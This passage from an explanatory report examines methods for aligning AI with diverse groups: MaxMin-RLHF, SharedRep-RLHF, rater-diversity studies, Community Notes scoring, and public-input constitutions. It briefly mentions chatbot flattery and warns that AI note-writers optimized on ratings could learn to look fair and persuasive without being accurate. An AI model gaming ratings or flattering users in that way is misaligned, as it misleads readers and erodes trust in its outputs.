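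## Do the alternatives to majority labels work better?

An alternative to majority labels could improve on them by making users more satisfied, narrowing the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, meeting an outside standard such as accuracy, or giving the people affected a fairer say. These aims can conflict. In the grant example, leaving out the grants satisfies 80% of users but fails the ones who need the chatbot most. Most published tests cover only one or two of these aims. For instance, the tests of jury learning and distributional reward models mainly measured how well these methods predict ratings or avoid harmful answers. Much of the case for Nash learning is theoretical.

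### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give each group of raters its own reward model and train the language model for whichever group is doing worst. If $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

This is the standard RLHF objective with the lowest group's average reward in place of a single reward. The developer doesn't need to know in advance who belongs to which group, but does need to know which comparisons came from the same person. Training works as follows:

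1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each rater to the group whose model best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each model on its own raters, and repeat step 2 until the groups settle.
4. Find the group with the lowest average reward under the current language model, and train the language model toward that group's reward.
5. Repeat step 4, since a different group may now be the worst off.

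All the groups in the experiments were simulated. In the first experiment, 80% of the raters wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A sentiment classifier determined the majority's choices, and text length determined the minority's. Standard RLHF on the mixed data produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. One review could satisfy both groups here, which isn't possible when groups want opposite things.

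In the larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated raters with different tastes. As the mix went from equal groups to ten majority raters for each minority rater, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, worse than guessing. The resulting chatbots beat the starting model for the minority 45–46% of the time. MaxMin's win rates for the same groups were 56–60%, but it learned from an even split of raters. Compared with a single reward model that also learned from an even split, MaxMin's win rates were 1 to 8 points higher for all six groups. With 50 test prompts, the margin of error on each win rate is about 14 points.

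MaxMin also has to compare one group's reward with another's, and pairwise comparisons don't provide a way to do that. Suppose again that mentioning grants lowers each high-income user's reward by 1 and raises each low-income student's by 10. If both groups start at 0, any mention of grants makes high-income users the worst off, so under MaxMin the chatbot never mentions grants. If high-income users start at 10 and low-income students at 0, the chatbot mentions grants 91% of the time, which brings both groups to 9.1. A Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish these cases, because adding a constant to all of a group's scores doesn't change its predictions.

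Developers can instead maximize a weighted average of the groups' rewards, but someone has to choose the weights. *MPO* (2025) attributes "notable practical limitations" to both this approach and MaxMin and proposes mixing preferences in a post-processing step.

### When the worst-off group is small

MaxMin has a serious weakness as a method for protecting groups that majority labels overlook, because a group with few raters has little data for its own reward model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the movie-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin served them worse as they shrank. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

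Their remedy works like Freedman's low-rank reward models, but weights the shared features separately for each group instead of each individual. If both groups care about correct answers, the majority's comparisons help the model learn to detect correctness for the minority too. The minority's weights still have to be learned from its own comparisons, so majority data can't show what is distinctive about the minority.

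These groups were also simulated. In the math task, correctness made up 20% of each group's score. The other 80% was brevity for the majority and, for the minority, how much an answer teaches by asking questions. The table shows how often each method's answers got a higher minority score than answers from a reference model trained on the true scores.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Math: MaxMin | Math: SharedRep |
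|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The abstract's "gain of up to 20% in win rate" is the 20.4-point difference on math problems with a 5% minority. On the same task, SharedRep did worse than MaxMin once the minority reached 15%. Sharing features seems to help most when a group has too little data of its own, and may worsen results when the group has enough. MaxMin's math results are also erratic. It did four times as well with a 1% minority as with a 5% one, so something besides the amount of data must have affected the results.

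Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons leave a free constant in each group's scores, so they assume a restricted form of reward function that makes the scores comparable. This assumption solves the mathematical problem but doesn't show that a score of 2 means the same benefit to both groups.

In both papers, success means equality between groups, as measured by scoring programs or by GPT-4. No members of a minority were asked whether they preferred the result. The main extra requirements are a reward model, or part of one, for each group, and data that identify either the raters or their groups.

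### Changing the raters, the scale and the merging rule

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, did use real people, recruiting 1,095 raters in the United States and Germany through Prolific for about $6,000 in total. Each rater read five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers.

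Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals, and Black raters rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White raters. These figures come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than average scores. People in the same group also disagreed a good deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 in each group.

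The researchers then trained seven open models on different versions of the ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score their answers. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 4.9 points higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 4.6 points higher with White raters' ratings than with Black raters'.

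These differences show that the choice of raters affects a model's behavior, but not that one group's ratings are better. The models trained on White and liberal ratings came closer to the AI judge's particular standard of emotional awareness. Black users might still prefer the models trained on Black raters' scores, but the study didn't measure their preferences. A developer who chose raters to maximize the judge's score could end up representing fewer people.

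For toxicity, the researchers also compared five ways of handling disagreement.

| Training labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority label | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement works 53% better than majority voting. But averaging the ratings (second row) did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average erases disagreement as thoroughly as a majority label does, since a 1 and a 5 become a 3. The advantage may therefore come from using information about how toxic each answer seemed rather than from preserving minority views. Majority labels were also barely better than asking one person, even though they require paying three.

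The size of the training sets is another possible explanation. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 labels for toxicity, while merging them leaves at most one for each of the 1,761 answers. Raters disagreed at least slightly on about 85% of answers, so requiring full agreement leaves only around 260. Training set size also complicates the comparison of rating scales. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198, but the yes-or-no version had fewer labels because it dropped all the neutral ratings.

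Models trained only to reduce toxicity lowered it by 0.243. Models trained for emotional awareness as well lowered it by only 0.159, and their emotional awareness was not detectably higher than that of the models trained on toxicity alone. The training algorithm had a larger effect. With both goals, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, but GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, lowered it by only 0.020.

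Ali and colleagues say that inclusive methods improve safety. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that keeping or averaging the ratings made these models less toxic by an outside standard. GPT-4o-mini's scores matched human experts' scores 85% of the time on 50 answers, but this agreement doesn't show that the raters were satisfied or that any group was better represented.

Letting raters accept several answers instead of choosing one might also help. Chua and colleagues used a form that allows this, but they trained no model on the results, so nobody knows how it would change a chatbot.

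### Community Notes

Community Notes is a crowd-rating system that has run at large scale without majority rule. Contributors on X, formerly Twitter, write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful or not. Twitter started the system in 2021 as Birdwatch. By October 2024, users had written more than 1.28 million notes and given 78.8 million ratings. Meta now offers a similar system, also called Community Notes, on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

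Birdwatch at first recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". This allowed a large group with one political outlook to approve notes that its opponents considered biased. Twitter replaced the rule with a scoring equation, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat r_{un}$ is the predicted rating of note $n$ by rater $u$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. $\mu$ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and $i_u$ is the rater's leniency. $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm learns from the ratings without data on anyone's politics. Their product is positive when the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The note's score is $i_n$, the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain. X shows the note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40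 (the thresholds and filters here are those of the 2022 version).

For example, suppose the same 100 people rate two notes, 90 with a viewpoint of −1 and 10 with a viewpoint of +1. Let $\mu$ be 0.2 and every rater's leniency be zero.

| | Viewpoint −1 | Viewpoint +1 | Total helpful | Note's viewpoint $f_n$ | Note's score $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | −0.5 | 0.3 |
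| Second note | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0 | 0.6 |

For the first note, the equation has to predict 1 for one side and 0 for the other, which it does with 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. For the second, it predicts 0.8 for everyone, and the viewpoint term contributes nothing. The old rule would have shown the first note and rejected the second. The new rule does the opposite, even though the first note has ten more votes.

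Real scores are lower because the fitting procedure penalizes large values, and it penalizes $i_n$ five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms. The algorithm therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever it can before attributing them to the note. With the published penalties applied to each rating and the raters' positions held fixed, the two notes score about 0.24 and 0.43, still on opposite sides of the threshold.

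The algorithm also filters raters. It computes provisional results, drops anyone whose early ratings matched those results less than 66% of the time, and recomputes the scores. This filter and another for people who write poor notes together remove about half of the raters. Like the Dawid-Skene method, the first filter can treat someone who notices mistakes that both sides miss as unreliable. After accounting for viewpoint, the algorithm gives the remaining raters equal influence. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes accounting for differences in rater quality as well, so that the system needs fewer ratings and is harder to manipulate.

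### Do the notes inform people, and do they arrive in time?

Twitter tested the notes on its own users in randomized surveys. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans also found the new method's notes more helpful than the alternatives, by about ten percentage points, and Democrats by about three. However, Twitter used this survey to choose among its candidate algorithms, so chance probably inflated the winner's result somewhat. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between the parties. That survey didn't test the 84% rule again, so the evidence that the new method is better comes from the data Twitter used to select it.

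In 2024, Allen and colleagues independently checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines that X had displayed, and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. The scoring equation doesn't measure truth, so this accuracy must come from the contributors. Approval from both sides seems to be a good sign of accuracy on such topics, but a false belief that both sides share would also pass. Both sides may also enjoy flattery, so the rule would not have prevented the GPT-4o problem.

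The notes also affect what people share. In Twitter's experiment, users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. But a note can't affect people who saw the post before the note appeared. Bloomberg found in 2023 that notes on false posts about the Israel–Hamas war typically took more than seven hours to appear. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that introducing the system had reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, and suggested the notes came too late.

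The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes it studied never appeared. Many of those were probably poor or unnecessary, but not all. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 283 misleading posts about the US election that had accurate notes, and found that X was not displaying the notes on 209 of them.

In fact-checking, showing no note may be acceptable if it avoids showing a partisan one. But a chatbot can't wait for both sides to agree before it answers a question about abortion or immigration, and if it refuses to answer, people can object to that too. Requiring support across the main political divide also doesn't protect minorities whose members are spread across both sides. Wojcik and colleagues used only one dimension to represent viewpoints, because a second hardly improved the predictions. Suppose that 2% of raters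 use wheelchairs and are spread evenly across that dimension. If they find a note insulting but everyone else on both sides likes it, X will show it.

Community Notes does well on approval across viewpoints and, where researchers have checked, on accuracy, but poorly on coverage and speed. Its raters are unpaid volunteers, so their labor costs the company little, but they are not a representative sample of users.

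### Training AI systems to write notes

X began a pilot in July 2025 that lets AI systems write notes, while people still decide which ones appear. That year, Li and colleagues proposed using the ratings to train such systems, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would learn from past ratings to predict how people with different viewpoints would judge a draft, and the AI system would learn to write notes that appeal to all of them. This resembles RLHF, except that the reward depends on support across viewpoints instead of average approval.

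AI writers could produce notes faster and cover more posts, which would address two of the system's main weaknesses. But optimizing them for ratings could weaken the link between approval and accuracy. A human contributor who wants both sides to accept a note usually has to find a good source. A model trained on millions of ratings might instead learn which phrases and kinds of source make a note *look* fair. Li and colleagues acknowledge that notes could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Raters would also have more notes to check, and the system already struggles to collect enough ratings.

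### Asking the public to write the principles

Developers can also ask people which principles a chatbot should follow. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this in a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative of US adults, voted on short statements about how an AI system should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

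They used Polis, an online tool that groups participants by their voting patterns and then looks for statements that every group supports. Apart from a correction for small numbers, a statement's score is the product of its approval rates in the groups. A statement with 90% approval in one group and 20% in another scores 0.18, while one with 60% in both scores 0.36, even though it would lose a simple vote if the first group were large enough. As with Community Notes, divisive proposals tend to drop out. Participants disagreed over whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so neither position made the final list.

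Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, or list of principles, for an AI judge to apply during training. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and raters found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

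These results measure raters' satisfaction and the model's performance against an outside standard. They don't show that participants would recognize the model's behavior as what they had voted for, since general principles leave many decisions to the AI judge. The claim to legitimacy rests on the process, much of which Anthropic controlled. It wrote the opening statements, moderated new ones, merged similar ideas and reworded them for training. It also decided how to use the result. Anthropic did not replace its own constitution with the public one, but it later added a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

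### OpenAI's collective alignment project

OpenAI's 2025 project also aimed to inform written principles, but it began with people's judgments of outputs. Just over 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to questions that involve values and explained their choices. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Where the rankings differed, OpenAI looked for changes to the document that would reflect the participants' views.

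Asking for explanations partly solves the problem Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raised, that a preference doesn't show the reason behind it. Starting from specific answers also makes it harder for people to approve a vague principle without noticing what it implies. But an average of about 50 people per country is too few to represent most of the countries, and participants could only rank the answers OpenAI gave them.

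OpenAI reported that participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. It adopted some of the changes that emerged from the disagreements and put off or rejected others. For example, participants were more open than OpenAI to political content tailored to particular audiences, but the company declined to allow it because of the risk of mass political targeting. OpenAI also put off allowing erotica for adults, saying that it needed to do more work on how to offer this safely.

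The main measure of success was therefore how closely the Model Spec matched participants' preferences, which is a form of satisfaction. When those preferences conflicted with an outside standard, in this case OpenAI's view of the risks, the company's view prevailed. This may have been right, since people who would enjoy tailored political messages don't bear all the harm of a propaganda campaign. But it means participants supplied evidence and, in Coyne's terms, had no authority. The same was true of Anthropic's project. To give the public authority, a company would have to say in advance which questions participants will settle, and accept their answers even when it disagrees.
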